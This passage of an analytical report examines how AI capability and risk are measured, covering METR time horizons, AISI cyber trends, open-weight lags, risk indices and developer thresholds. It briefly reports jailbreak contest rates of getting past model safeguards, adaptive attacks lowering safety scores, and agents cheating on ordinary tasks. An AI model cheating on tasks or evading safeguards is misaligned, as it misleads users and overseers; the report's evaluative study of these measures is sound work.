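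However, surveys don't measure whether models have improved. Emotional use of AI could rise because an app became cheaper or more fashionable, even if every model stayed the same. Surveys and trials also take too long to repeat for each release, and placing their results beside capability scores can make a social trend look like a technical one. Persuasion experiments belong in a capability report because the same experiment can be used to compare models. Surveys fit better in a separate chapter, with the same questions in every edition. Tests of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whatever they say, could connect that chapter to the capability results, since testers can run them on every new model.

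### Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker

The American company Gray Swan already publishes such tests in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public website with 17 benchmarks and 78 model reports. The tracker covers chemical and biological misuse, manipulation, loss of control and more general risks such as bias. It measures safeguards and behaviour more than raw ability. Unlike the Institute's report, it names the models, and Gray Swan adds results as developers release new models.

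For misuse, the tracker gives the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards in one attempt. It also gives the share of runs in which an agent cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table shows results from November 2026. Lower scores are better on all three measures.

| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse | Cheating on tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
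| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

At GPT-6.2 Astra's 2.9% rate for biological misuse, an attacker who made 50 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 77% of the time. But real attempts are not independent, because people differ in skill and learn as they go. In Gray Swan's November contest, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages, more than 1,200 each on average, and 2.8% of the messages got past a model's safeguards. Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, succeeded at all. Some of the others may have given up early, but an average across all attempts is still a poor guide to how either a beginner or a specialist would do. The Institute's expert hours are a better measure for specialists.

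Gray Swan sells security testing and protection for AI systems, so it benefits when customers worry about weaknesses. It also has reason to stay on good terms with developers who might hire it. In December it added a result for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL with the label "Gray Swan Cygnet", a name the company has used for its own hardened models. It appears to be scoring its own product alongside other companies' models, on a benchmark it wrote and whose questions it keeps private.

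Several of Gray Swan's practices reduce this concern. It has an independence policy, says it publishes every result, and hides the models' identities from contest participants so they can't favour one company. But outsiders can't check the private questions, and the Institute's finding about capability and robustness isn't independent confirmation, because it comes from joint work with Gray Swan. Another organisation could provide a stronger check by testing several of the same models with its own private questions and seeing whether they ranked in the same order.

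## Turning test scores into trends

Testers start with a table of runs, each marked as a success or a failure. They average the runs, estimate the uncertainty, convert the success rates into a quantity they can track for years, and fit a growth rate to it. Their choices in these steps can change the trend line on the report's chart even if the models stay the same.

### Error bars

The AI Security Institute gets a score's standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the task success rates by the square root of the number of tasks. Suppose a model's success rates on five tasks, with ten runs each, are 1.0, 0.8, 0.3, 0.1 and 0. The mean is 2.2/5, or 0.44. The squared distances from the mean add up to 0.772, and dividing by one less than the number of tasks gives

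*s* = √(0.772 / 4) ≈ 0.44

*SE* = 0.44 / √5 ≈ 0.20

A rough 95% interval extends two standard errors on either side of the mean, from 0.04 to 0.84, so five tasks provide very little information about how good the model is.

Increasing the runs per task from ten to a hundred would shrink the error bar only from 0.20 to about 0.19, because random variation between runs contributes a standard error of only about 0.04 here. Most of the rest comes from differences between tasks, so using four times as many tasks of the same kind would halve the error bar.

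These error bars can also hide a real difference between two models. If a second model scores 1.0, 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 on the same tasks, its mean is 0.54 and the two error bars overlap almost completely. But the second model does at least as well as the first on every task, and the differences average 0.10 with a standard error of only 0.03. A producer who wants to compare models should therefore also publish the uncertainty in the difference.

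The standard error estimates how much the score would vary if the testers drew a fresh set of similar, independent tasks. It does not account for whether the tasks resemble real work, how much a better scaffold or a larger budget would raise the score, consistent errors by a model judge, cheating, or leaked answers. A score with a narrow error bar can still be wrong for any of these reasons.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

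A success rate is hard to follow for long because it depends on the mix of easy and hard tasks and can't rise above 100%. METR's time horizon avoids some of this by placing every task on a scale of human working time. METR (2026) models the chance that an AI agent completes a task as

*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln *h* − ln *t*)))

Here *t* is the time a skilled person needs, *h* is the model's time horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *P* is 1/(1 + 1), or 50%. The time horizon is therefore the task length at which the fitted curve crosses 50%. For any other success rate *p*, the corresponding task length is

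*t*ₚ = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β)

Suppose a model completes 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. A curve with *h* = 60 minutes and β = 1 passes through all three points, since the formula then reduces to 1/(1 + *t*/60). The model's 50% horizon is one hour and its 80% horizon is 15 minutes. With a shallower slope of β = 0.5, the 50% horizon would still be one hour, but the 80% horizon would be less than four minutes.

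Real results don't fit the curve exactly, so METR chooses the values of *h* and β that make the observed successes and failures most likely. It gives a task less weight if it belongs to a large family of similar tasks. To get a confidence interval, it repeatedly resamples the task families, tasks and runs at random and refits the curve each time.

The horizon measures the difficulty of a task in human hours, though it is often mistaken for the length of time an agent can work alone. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

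### Objections to the time horizon

#### The human times

METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks and uses the geometric mean of their successful times as each task's length. If two people succeeded in one hour and four hours, the task's length would be two hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the 228 tasks have no usable human times, so METR uses an expert's estimate for those.

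Both kinds of figure are noisy. METR found that 80% of individual human attempts fell within about a factor of three of the task's true length, and 80% of estimates fell within a factor of four. The longest recorded task lengths are the most likely to be overestimates, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. Correcting for this might lower the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%.

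METR also thinks its task times are probably longer than those of someone who does similar work every day, because its contractors start each task without any background. It suggests reading a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours.

Errors in human times affect the growth rate much less. If every task took humans half as long as METR believes, every model's horizon would halve and the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested this by carrying the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. Horizons changed by a factor of 2.3 in either direction when all the times were off by as much as people typically differ from one another. Counting failed human attempts, which METR's average ignores, raised horizons by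 28% to 47%.

The growth rate could still be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, because those tasks would then look shorter, relative to the easier ones, than they really are. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and asked METR for the data.

#### Human time as a measure of difficulty

Tasks that take people longer are not always harder for models. When Nguyen and Fithian estimated from the data how human time relates to difficulty for AI, they found that difficulty barely increased between 2 and 30 minutes. Elsewhere, the relationship was close to the one METR assumes. Moving from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier for models than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the rise on METR's chart falls in this 2-to-30-minute range, so equal steps on the chart do not always represent equal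 progress. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the growth is exponential.

The shape of the curve can also distort horizon estimates. METR's formula predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail them, and the fitted curve flattens to fit those failures. When METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results had only improved. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours. Other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

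#### Too few long tasks

METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in each direction. For example, when METR left out the publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 12 hours to just over seven. Almost all of the drop came from a few optimisation tasks that the model did well on. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop simply shows how much a few tasks can matter.

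The problem grew as models improved. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. METR estimated "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June 2026, METR could not produce a robust figure for GPT-5.6 Sol.

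#### The choice of 50%

Critics ask why METR uses a 50% success rate, since few employers would accept a worker who fails half the time. METR answers that stricter horizons are hard to measure. In the example above, the 99% horizon would be 60 × (1/99) minutes, or about 36 seconds, so METR would need many very short tasks to measure it, and a single broken task could spoil the result. METR also publishes an 80% horizon. Because its trend is similar to the 50% horizon's, METR expects stricter horizons to follow a similar trend too.

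This is a fair defence of the growth rate, but it doesn't help a reader who wants to know what a model can do reliably. A model's chance of success varies between tasks of similar length, so a 50% horizon doesn't mean it has an even chance on each one. GPT-5's horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Users have to check all of its work on such tasks unless they know which ones it always gets right.

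### METR's revisions in 2026

In January, METR (2026) increased its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It had human completion times for only five of those 31, but the extra tasks still reduced the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

The new suite also changed METR's earlier estimates. Those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. Lower estimates for early models and higher ones for later models made the trend line steeper, shortening the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR attributes the change mainly to the tasks, which probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, and to random noise. It also moved its tests to Inspect, the AI Security Institute's open-source testing software, but the same tasks gave similar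 horizons on the old and new software.

METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, partly because developers had withdrawn some of the old ones. To cover the full period since 2019, it had to combine the new estimates with its old estimates for the earliest models. The doubling time for the combined series stayed at about seven months.

In March, METR corrected a mistake in the fitting procedure, a penalty that made all the curves too shallow. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. METR had been publishing the affected figures for months, so anyone who quotes a horizon should give the date of the estimate as well as the model's name.

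In the November update by Kinniment and colleagues, METR's staff rated models' work on some open-ended tasks against a standard. Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Such ratings show improvement, but nobody can calculate a doubling time from them. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects that trends will remain difficult to establish for work that is hard to check.

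### Doubling times

If a horizon grows from *h*₁ to *h*₂ over a period *D*, and the growth is exponential, the doubling time is

*T* = *D* × ln 2 / ln(*h*₂/*h*₁)

With more than two models, testers usually plot the base-2 logarithm of each horizon against release date and fit a straight line. The doubling time is one divided by the slope.

The AI Security Institute's Trends Report gives only loose endpoints for the length of cyber tasks that models could complete: "less than ten minutes" early in 2023 and "over an hour" by the middle of 2025. If these were exactly ten and 60 minutes, 29 months apart, the doubling time would be 29 × ln 2/ln 6, or about 11 months. The Institute's published figure is eight months, which would require slightly more than a twelvefold rise over the same period. A rise from five minutes to 62, or from six to 74, would produce that figure and still fit the Institute's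 wording.

The Institute may well have calculated the figure correctly, since it fitted a trend to all its data and had the exact values. But readers can't reproduce the calculation from the text, and one plausible reading gives a doubling time three months longer. A small table of each model's horizon, interval and release date would solve this, and the models could remain anonymous.

The difference matters because growth compounds. A quantity that doubles every *T* months grows by a factor of 2^(12/*T*) in a year, which is 2.8 if it doubles every eight months and 8 if it doubles every four. After two years, the factors are 8 and 64, so a one-hour horizon would become either eight hours, a working day, or 64 hours, more than a working week and a half.

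| Series | Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, cyber, November 2025 estimate | Chart starts in early 2023 | 8 months | 2.8-fold |
| METR, software, combined series | 2019 to 2025 | 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| AISI, cyber, February 2026 estimate | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9-fold |
| METR, software, January 2026 suite | Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| METR, software, January 2026 suite | Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

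The three METR rows describe the same field, but their yearly growth differs by a factor of five, mainly because they start at different dates. A later start leaves fewer models to fit, so each one has more effect on the result. METR's interval for the 131-day figure runs from 107 to 161 days, or from 10.6-fold to 4.8-fold growth a year. METR gave no interval for the 89-day figure.

Forecasts depend heavily on which row of the table is used. In January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, Cotra calculated that the long-run trend would give somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised the forecast to 24 hours in case the faster recent pace continued, but within two months considered that much too conservative. A five-hour horizon that doubles every four months reaches 40 hours in a year. Recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about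 that length, which fits the faster rate, although METR measured them on a different set of tasks.

The faster rate may not last. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January revision, links the speed-up to reinforcement learning. It predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once that kind of training uses a sizeable share of developers' computing budgets. Growth on benchmarks may also differ from growth in real work. Naam found that the horizon OpenAI measured on its own internal work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied.

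### The cyber series after the Trends Report

In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* revised the eight-month figure. The Institute had estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks models can complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The February estimate uses the 80% horizon, while the Trends Report charted the 50% horizon, but this difference doesn't explain the drop, because the Institute's November estimate was eight months at both levels.

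The starting date might explain some of the difference between the two estimates. The February estimate begins when reasoning models appeared, and the chart in the Trends Report begins almost two years earlier. If the November estimate used the chart's whole period, slower growth in 2023 and 2024 would have lengthened the estimate. The Institute could separate the two effects by publishing both estimates for the same period.

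Leaving out any one model gave a doubling time of between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so no single model is responsible for the faster figure. AISI also calculated an 80% doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software results over the same period. The two series include models from many of the same companies, so they are not fully independent, but they use different tasks, which makes it less likely that a quirk of one task suite produced the trend.

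Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than even the faster trend predicted. The Institute could not tell how much better because its suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, the longest of which takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six, and GPT-5.5 succeeded on every attempt at five of them. A time horizon depends on where success begins to fall as tasks get longer, so when a model succeeds on nearly everything, horizons of 20 and 200 hours fit the data almost equally well.

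The Institute kept these figures measurable by limiting each attempt to 2.5 million tokens and using a simple scaffold. Without the limit, success rates were so high that the Institute could not calculate horizons. The limit lets readers compare models over time, but it understates what recent models can do and how fast they are improving.

The human times for almost two-thirds of the tasks in the suite are experts' estimates, and the Institute timed only a few people on the six longest tasks. It handles these limitations well in how it words a result. It writes that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take experts 16 minutes, with 2.5 million tokens per task, if the tasks resemble those in its suite. A time horizon is easy to misread without the success rate, token budget and kind of task.

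### Best-so-far lines

A step line of the highest scores so far, like those in the Trends Report, suits a report about risk because a dangerous ability matters as soon as one available model has it. The line doesn't show how many models are close behind, so it could look the same whether one company is far ahead or ten are level. The difference matters to the government, which could talk to a single leading company but would have a much wider problem with ten.

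A record line also makes some luck look like progress. Suppose ten models are equally good, with a true score of 50% and a standard error of five points. The highest of their ten measured scores will average about 58%. If the models are tested one after another, the record line will rise by about eight points on average, even though none is better than the first. The effect is larger when testers run more models or use fewer tasks. Retesting each new record-holder on fresh tasks would remove most of the effect.

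A flat stretch can also be misleading because testers may not have run the best model of the period. METR warns that its chart is not a complete record of the most capable models, and in May 2026 it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among those it had not measured. Marking untested releases along the date axis would show readers where a flat line reflects missing data.

Plotting a later version's score at the original release date, as the AI Security Institute did for some older models, can also distort the trend. Suppose a developer released a model with a ten-minute horizon in January 2024, and an August update raised this to 20 minutes. A new model with a 40-minute horizon came out in January 2025. Comparing the two models as released gives two doublings in a year, or a doubling time of six months. Plotting the updated score at January 2024 gives one doubling, or a doubling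 time of 12 months.

The same practice at the recent end of a chart would instead make growth look faster. This is a current concern because notable jumps do not always need a new release, as AISI pointed out after testing the newer version of Mythos Preview. The simplest remedy is to plot each version as a separate point at its own release date.

### The lag between open-weight and closed models

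In 2025, the AI Security Institute measured how far open models lag behind closed ones. For each leading closed model, it found the first open model to reach or exceed the same score and counted the months between their release dates. The lag was four months on Artificial Analysis's eight benchmarks of maths, coding, reasoning and languages, and eight months on METR's time horizons.

The number of models tested could also help explain the difference, along with developers' focus on mainstream benchmarks and open models' possible weakness on long tasks. If METR never tested the first open model to catch up, the lag would be measured to a later model and would look longer. The Institute calls the eight-month figure an upper bound.

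The main difficulty with this method is closed models that no open model has matched yet. Suppose an open model takes four months to match one closed model, while a second closed model is still unmatched after nine. The average for completed matches would be four months, although the second lag is already more than twice that. The Institute marked unmatched models on its chart of benchmark scores, which is better than leaving them out, but a single headline figure can't show them. The trend is uncertain for the same reason. The gap narrowed for a year and a half up to January 2025, and after that its size depended on the test.

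AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, reports an estimated lag of four to seven months on the Institute's own cyber tests, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. For this estimate, the Institute matched models in the other direction, starting from an open model and looking back for a closed one of similar ability.

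| Open-weight model | Test | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 70 short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones cyber range | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones cyber range | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

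The last row falls outside the headline range, which covers only the best open-weight model. The short tasks provide stronger evidence because there are more of them. The Institute used the 70 short tasks that it could compare with its older results, and it got the same matches when it ran its full suite of 96 tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens. But the estimated lag changes in jumps because it depends on which model is the closest match. If GLM-5.2 had done slightly worse on the short tasks, its closest match might have been Opus 4.5, and the lag would have grown by about three months.

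Other testers reached similar conclusions. 4o4 AI describes an independent study that placed GLM-5, an earlier open-weight model, 5.7 months behind the closed frontier in offensive cyber work. The American institute CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in cyber when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

Comparing an open model with earlier closed models shows how old its abilities are. Defenders need to know how long it will take an open model to match today's best closed one, and after a sudden advance that time can differ from the current lag. GLM-5.2 matched a model from February, before the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. The Institute cautions that its result does not predict how soon open models will make the same jump.

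The lag between a model and the leader can shorten even as the difference in ability grows. If time horizons double every eight months, a model eight months behind has half the leader's horizon. If they double every four months, a model six months behind has about 35% of it. Reports should therefore give the difference in both scores and months.

The open models have a price advantage. AISI found that, at the developers' advertised prices, the closed model Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 on tasks that both always solved. An attacker could therefore make more than 40 attempts with the open model for the price of one with the closed model, so a lag measured at equal token limits may overstate how much time defenders have.

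## Turning test scores into risk ratings and threshold decisions

A time horizon or a best-so-far line shows how far models have advanced, but not how dangerous they are. Judging danger from a score requires assumptions about who will use the model, how well its safeguards will hold and how much damage a success would do. Concordia AI builds its assumptions into a formula, Shanghai AI Laboratory sets warning lines, and the AI Security Institute mostly leaves the judgement to its readers. Developers face the same problem when they decide which capabilities should delay a release.

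### Combining capability and safety in one number

Concordia AI gives each model a capability score and a safety score in each domain, then combines them into a risk index. The index rises with capability and falls with safety, so its publisher has to decide how much danger good safeguards can cancel out. A simple formula, which is an illustration and not Concordia AI's own, makes that decision visible:

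*R* = *C* × (1 − *w* × *S*/100)

Here *C* is the capability score and *S* the safety score, both out of 100, and *w* is the weight given to safeguards. If *w* is 0, the index depends only on capability, and if *w* is 1, a perfect safety score reduces it to zero.

Suppose Model A is capable and has strong safeguards, scoring 90 for both capability and safety. Model B is less capable and has almost no safeguards, scoring 50 for capability and 20 for safety.

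| Weight given to safeguards | Model A's index | Model B's index | Riskier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 50 | A |
| 0.25 | 70 | 48 | A |
| 0.5 | 50 | 45 | A |
| 0.75 | 29 | 43 | B |
| 1 | 9 | 40 | B |

The ranking reverses at a weight of about 0.56. A weight near 1 is suitable for assessing the risk from casual users who give up after a refusal, and one near 0 for attackers who can get past the safeguards. If Model A's developer published its parameters, attackers could remove its safeguards, and Model A would be the more dangerous model at every weight in the table.

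The safety score depends on how hard the testers try. In Concordia AI's own assessment, attackers who adapted their prompts cut the safety scores of DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 by roughly 40 to 65 points. A 50-point drop in Model A's safety score would raise its index at full weight from 9 to 54, higher than Model B's would be even with no safeguards.

A single number also makes it easy to name a winner. In its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, the Center for AI Safety called Claude Opus 4.5 the safest frontier model at the time because it had the lowest score on the center's risk dashboard. Different tests or weights might have produced a different winner.

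Concordia AI also publishes the Risk Pareto Frontier, a comparison that needs no weights. A model is on this frontier if no other model has both a higher capability score and a lower safety score. Models A and B would both be on it, because A is more capable and B is less safe. The frontier can't rank the two, but it identifies the models that deserve attention under any reasonable weighting. In Concordia AI's first report, most models on the frontier were reasoning models, which had much higher capability scores than other models but about the same safety scores.

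### The rises of 2025 and 2026

For that first report, Concordia AI tracked the highest risk index any model had reached so far. Over the year to the third quarter of 2025, this record rose by 31% in cyber-offence, 38% in biology, 17% in chemistry and 50% in loss of control. The index is a constructed scale, so a 50% rise doesn't mean that a disaster became 50% more likely.

A record can also rise while many models get safer. The GPT and Claude families' indices stayed low throughout the year. Those of DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models rose early and then fell in the three misuse domains, while Grok's index rose sharply for loss of control and Hunyuan's for biology. A government worried about the most dangerous model available should look at the record, but a company choosing a supplier would learn more from each family's indices.

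In August 2026, Concordia AI announced that risk indices had risen severalfold, compared with earlier yearly rises of 17% to 50%, and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Version 2.0 of its platform was then less than a month old. Models had certainly improved since the earlier figures, most visibly in cyber-offence, but a new version can also bring new benchmarks, weights or scales, any of which could move every model's index at once. The latest rise is so much larger than the earlier ones that a change of method is a serious possibility.

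Scoring an older model under both versions would separate the two causes. If *I*₁ is the index under the old version and *I*₂ the index under the new one, then

*I*₂(new model) / *I*₁(old model) = [*I*₂(new model) / *I*₂(old model)] × [*I*₂(old model) / *I*₁(old model)]

The first factor on the right is the change in the models and the second is the change in the method. Suppose an old model scored 20 under version 1 and 50 under version 2, and a new model scores 80 under version 2. The reported score would rise fourfold, but the models would account for a factor of only 1.6 and the method for a factor of 2.5. The same check applies to the threshold. If models from 2025 also cross it under version 2.0, the crossing does not show that the 2026 models have advanced. Anyone quoting the severalfold rise needs the older models' scores on the new platform to know how much of it comes from the models.

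### Yellow and red lines

Shanghai AI Laboratory sorts its results into green, yellow and red zones instead of computing an index. A red line marks an outcome the laboratory considers intolerable, and a yellow line marks an early warning. Models below the yellow line are in the green zone, and developers can deploy them with routine monitoring. Models in the yellow zone need stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. If a model is in the red zone, developers should suspend development, deployment or both.

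The two lines need different kinds of evidence. A test can show that a model has reached a warning level, for example by completing a certain kind of attack in a simulation. A red line concerns what would happen in the world, so the laboratory also needs a view of who would use the model and what would stop them. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, adopt the laboratory's lines and group these questions under four headings:

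- the deployment environment, meaning where and under what controls people use the model;
- the threat source, such as a malicious user, a misaligned model or an operator's mistake;
- the enabling capability that makes the harm possible;
- society's resilience, meaning its capacity to withstand the harm and recover.

A model crosses a threshold when the first three together exceed what society can absorb. Tse and colleagues recommend judging all four together, without a separate test for each. This is realistic, since a country that screens DNA orders can tolerate a more capable biology model than one that doesn't. But it means two competent assessors could put the same model in different zones, and an outsider would need their reasoning as well as their scores to see why.

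In the laboratory's first report, F1.0, every recent frontier model fell in the green or yellow zone and none crossed a red line. F1.5 found that recent reasoning models were considerably better at persuasion than earlier ones. For that report, the laboratory also added 17 complex scenarios to its cyber benchmark, PACEbench, and examined agents that expand their own memory and tools. These additions make F1.5 a better picture of current risks, but they also mean that a model's zone in F1.0 and its successor's zone in F1.5 rest partly on different tests. Zones are more useful for deciding what to do with a model than for measuring progress, because a model can improve a great deal without changing colour.

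Tse and colleagues examine threshold decisions for open-weight models. A company that runs a model on its own servers can block accounts, filter answers or withdraw the model, but it loses these controls once it publishes the parameters. They therefore argue that an open-weight model should count as crossing a misuse threshold at a lower level of capability than a closed one. Testers should also measure what a well-resourced attacker could get from the model by training it further, since its behaviour on release day is little evidence of that.

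| Zone | Condition for an open-weight model | Release decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Risk is acceptable even if someone removes the safeguards | Publish the parameters, with documentation and monitoring |
| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only with protections from the developer and hosting platforms | Stage or restrict the release, for example to vetted researchers |
| Red | The model crosses a red line | Suspend the release and re-evaluate |

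Tse and colleagues are from Concordia AI and Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, so Z.AI will have to apply these rules to its own products. They cite GLM-5.3 as an example of a staged release. Vetted security partners tested it first, more customers then got access, and Z.AI released the parameters only after the safety evaluations. This shows that a developer of open-weight models can delay releasing the parameters, but the example would be stronger if an outside body had decided when the evaluations were good enough.

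### Trends without a rating

The AI Security Institute's Trends Report gives capability milestones for each domain, such as the first expert-level cyber task that a model completed. It does not use an index or coloured zones, or give an overall judgement of how dangerous the models are.

Leaving out a risk rating is sensible for several reasons. The Institute's tests can overstate real-world ability in some ways and understate it in others, and a rating would have to correct for both. The report doesn't name the models, so readers couldn't use a rating to choose between them. The Institute also withholds details of its most sensitive tests, so outsiders couldn't check a rating. Without one, officials can apply their own assumptions, and a hospital regulator and an intelligence agency may reasonably draw different conclusions from the same cyber score.

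The drawback is that readers make up their own ratings from the summary. "Expert-level" and "60% better than experts" sound like judgements about danger to anyone who doesn't know the tests. The Institute has also moved closer to judging particular models. It treated the Zero Energy results as consistent with OpenAI's highest cyber rating, which in effect endorsed a threshold decision even though the Institute had not set a threshold of its own.

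### Why companies' thresholds are hard to compare

A threshold adds a required response to a rating. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of threshold. An enabling capability threshold marks the point at which a model could cause extreme harm without safeguards. An acceptable training or deployment threshold determines whether a model with that capability is safe enough to use or develop further once safeguards are in place. The Forum is an industry body, and the distinction reflects how its members work, since they can still sell a model that has crossed the capability threshold.

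Sixteen developers committed to setting such thresholds at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, but each wrote its own. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared three companies' cyber thresholds as they stood in July 2026.

| Company | Condition | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None. An earlier policy had postponed the decision, and version 3.0 dropped the category | Not applicable |
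| Google DeepMind | The model helps high-impact attacks enough to add severe expected harm | Outcome |
| OpenAI, "High" | The model automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Capability |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | The model does much the same against hardened targets without human guidance | Capability |

A model could meet OpenAI's "High" condition but not Google DeepMind's. For example, a model that only a few trusted engineers can use may be able to automate an attack without adding much expected harm.

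Anterola and colleagues illustrate the consequences with two releases from April 2026. OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as "High", added safeguards and started a restricted-access programme. Claude Mythos Preview did better on the cyber range The Last Ones and would also have met OpenAI's definition, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold for it to trigger. Anthropic could still take precautions for other reasons, but outsiders had no published commitment to hold it to.

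Similar wording doesn't solve the problem either. All three companies' lower biological thresholds concern help for people with limited expertise, but Anthropic has acknowledged that it is hard to be confident whether a model passes its own. It also wrote that its higher threshold, read literally, already covers many models, and that this reading doesn't match the risks the policy is about. When the company that wrote a threshold can't apply it with confidence, benchmark scores aren't enough for a monitoring report to establish whether a model passes it.

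The choice of baseline is another difficulty. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology uses a fixed baseline, comparing a model's help with the tools available in 2021. A company can instead measure marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what is already available. This avoids counting help that anyone can get elsewhere, but the baseline rises with every release. If each new model adds 10% to the existing risk and each increase seems acceptable, the total more than doubles after eight releases (1.1^8 ≈ 2.14). Tse and colleagues recommend baseline comparisons but warn about this accumulation and ask developers to review the cumulative trend. Fixed baselines are better suited to a monitoring report because, like fixed test conditions, they keep results comparable over time.

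Outside reviewers have criticised the frameworks as a whole. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review by SaferAI, scored twelve of them on 65 criteria, and the best got about a third of the available marks. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes existing thresholds as largely qualitative or based on capability. In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute asked companies to set quantitative thresholds tied to risk.

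### A common threshold based on expected harm

Anterola and colleagues try to supply such numbers. For each type of attack, they calculate expected yearly harm as

*E* = *N* × *P* × *h*

where *N* is the number of attempts in a year, *P* is the chance that an attempt succeeds and *h* is the average harm from a success. Suppose criminals make 10,000 attempts a year, 5% succeed and each success costs $100,000. The expected harm is $50 million. If AI raises the number of attempts to 12,000 and the success rate to 10%, the harm becomes $120 million, so AI has added $70 million.

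They then multiply the added harm by a factor for the type of release. The factor is 1 for access through a public interface and lower for restricted access, and it can be higher for open weights. If vetting customers cut the factor to 0.1, the added harm in the example would fall to $7 million. The same model can therefore be acceptable under one type of release and unacceptable under another, which a threshold based only on capability can't account for.

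For the real calculation, they start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year (range $100 billion to $1 trillion). They estimate that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion. California and New York use $1 billion of damage in their definitions of a catastrophic risk. To keep the added damage below that figure, restricted access would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the level under public access.

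Most of these numbers are assumptions, as the researchers acknowledge. They set the figures for individual attack types so that they added up to $500 billion, and they cite no evidence for the release factors. They also count no benefit from defenders' use of AI. About 73% of the added harm comes from phishing and other common crime, where defensive AI is probably most mature. If defenders prevented three-quarters of that harm, the total added harm would still be $30.7 billion.

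Anterola and colleagues put most weight on the finding that damage from public access exceeds $1 billion even with the lowest estimate of worldwide cybercrime, $500 billion. But $1 billion is only 0.2% of that estimate, so any tool that increased cybercrime by more than 0.2% would fail the test. The state laws also concern damage from a single incident, whereas the calculation adds up a year of mostly small crimes, so the researchers treat the $1 billion as a rough reference. Even so, the threshold gives little help in distinguishing a dangerous model from a merely useful one, because such a small increase in cybercrime can cross it.

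Their proposed minimum threshold is based on a test result rather than the dollar figures. A company would have to strengthen its safeguards once a model completed The Last Ones with a budget of 100 million tokens, in a fixed set-up and within a number of attempts chosen in advance. No model had done so before 2026, and an outside tester can check the result, which makes this rule much more practical than most of the companies' own.

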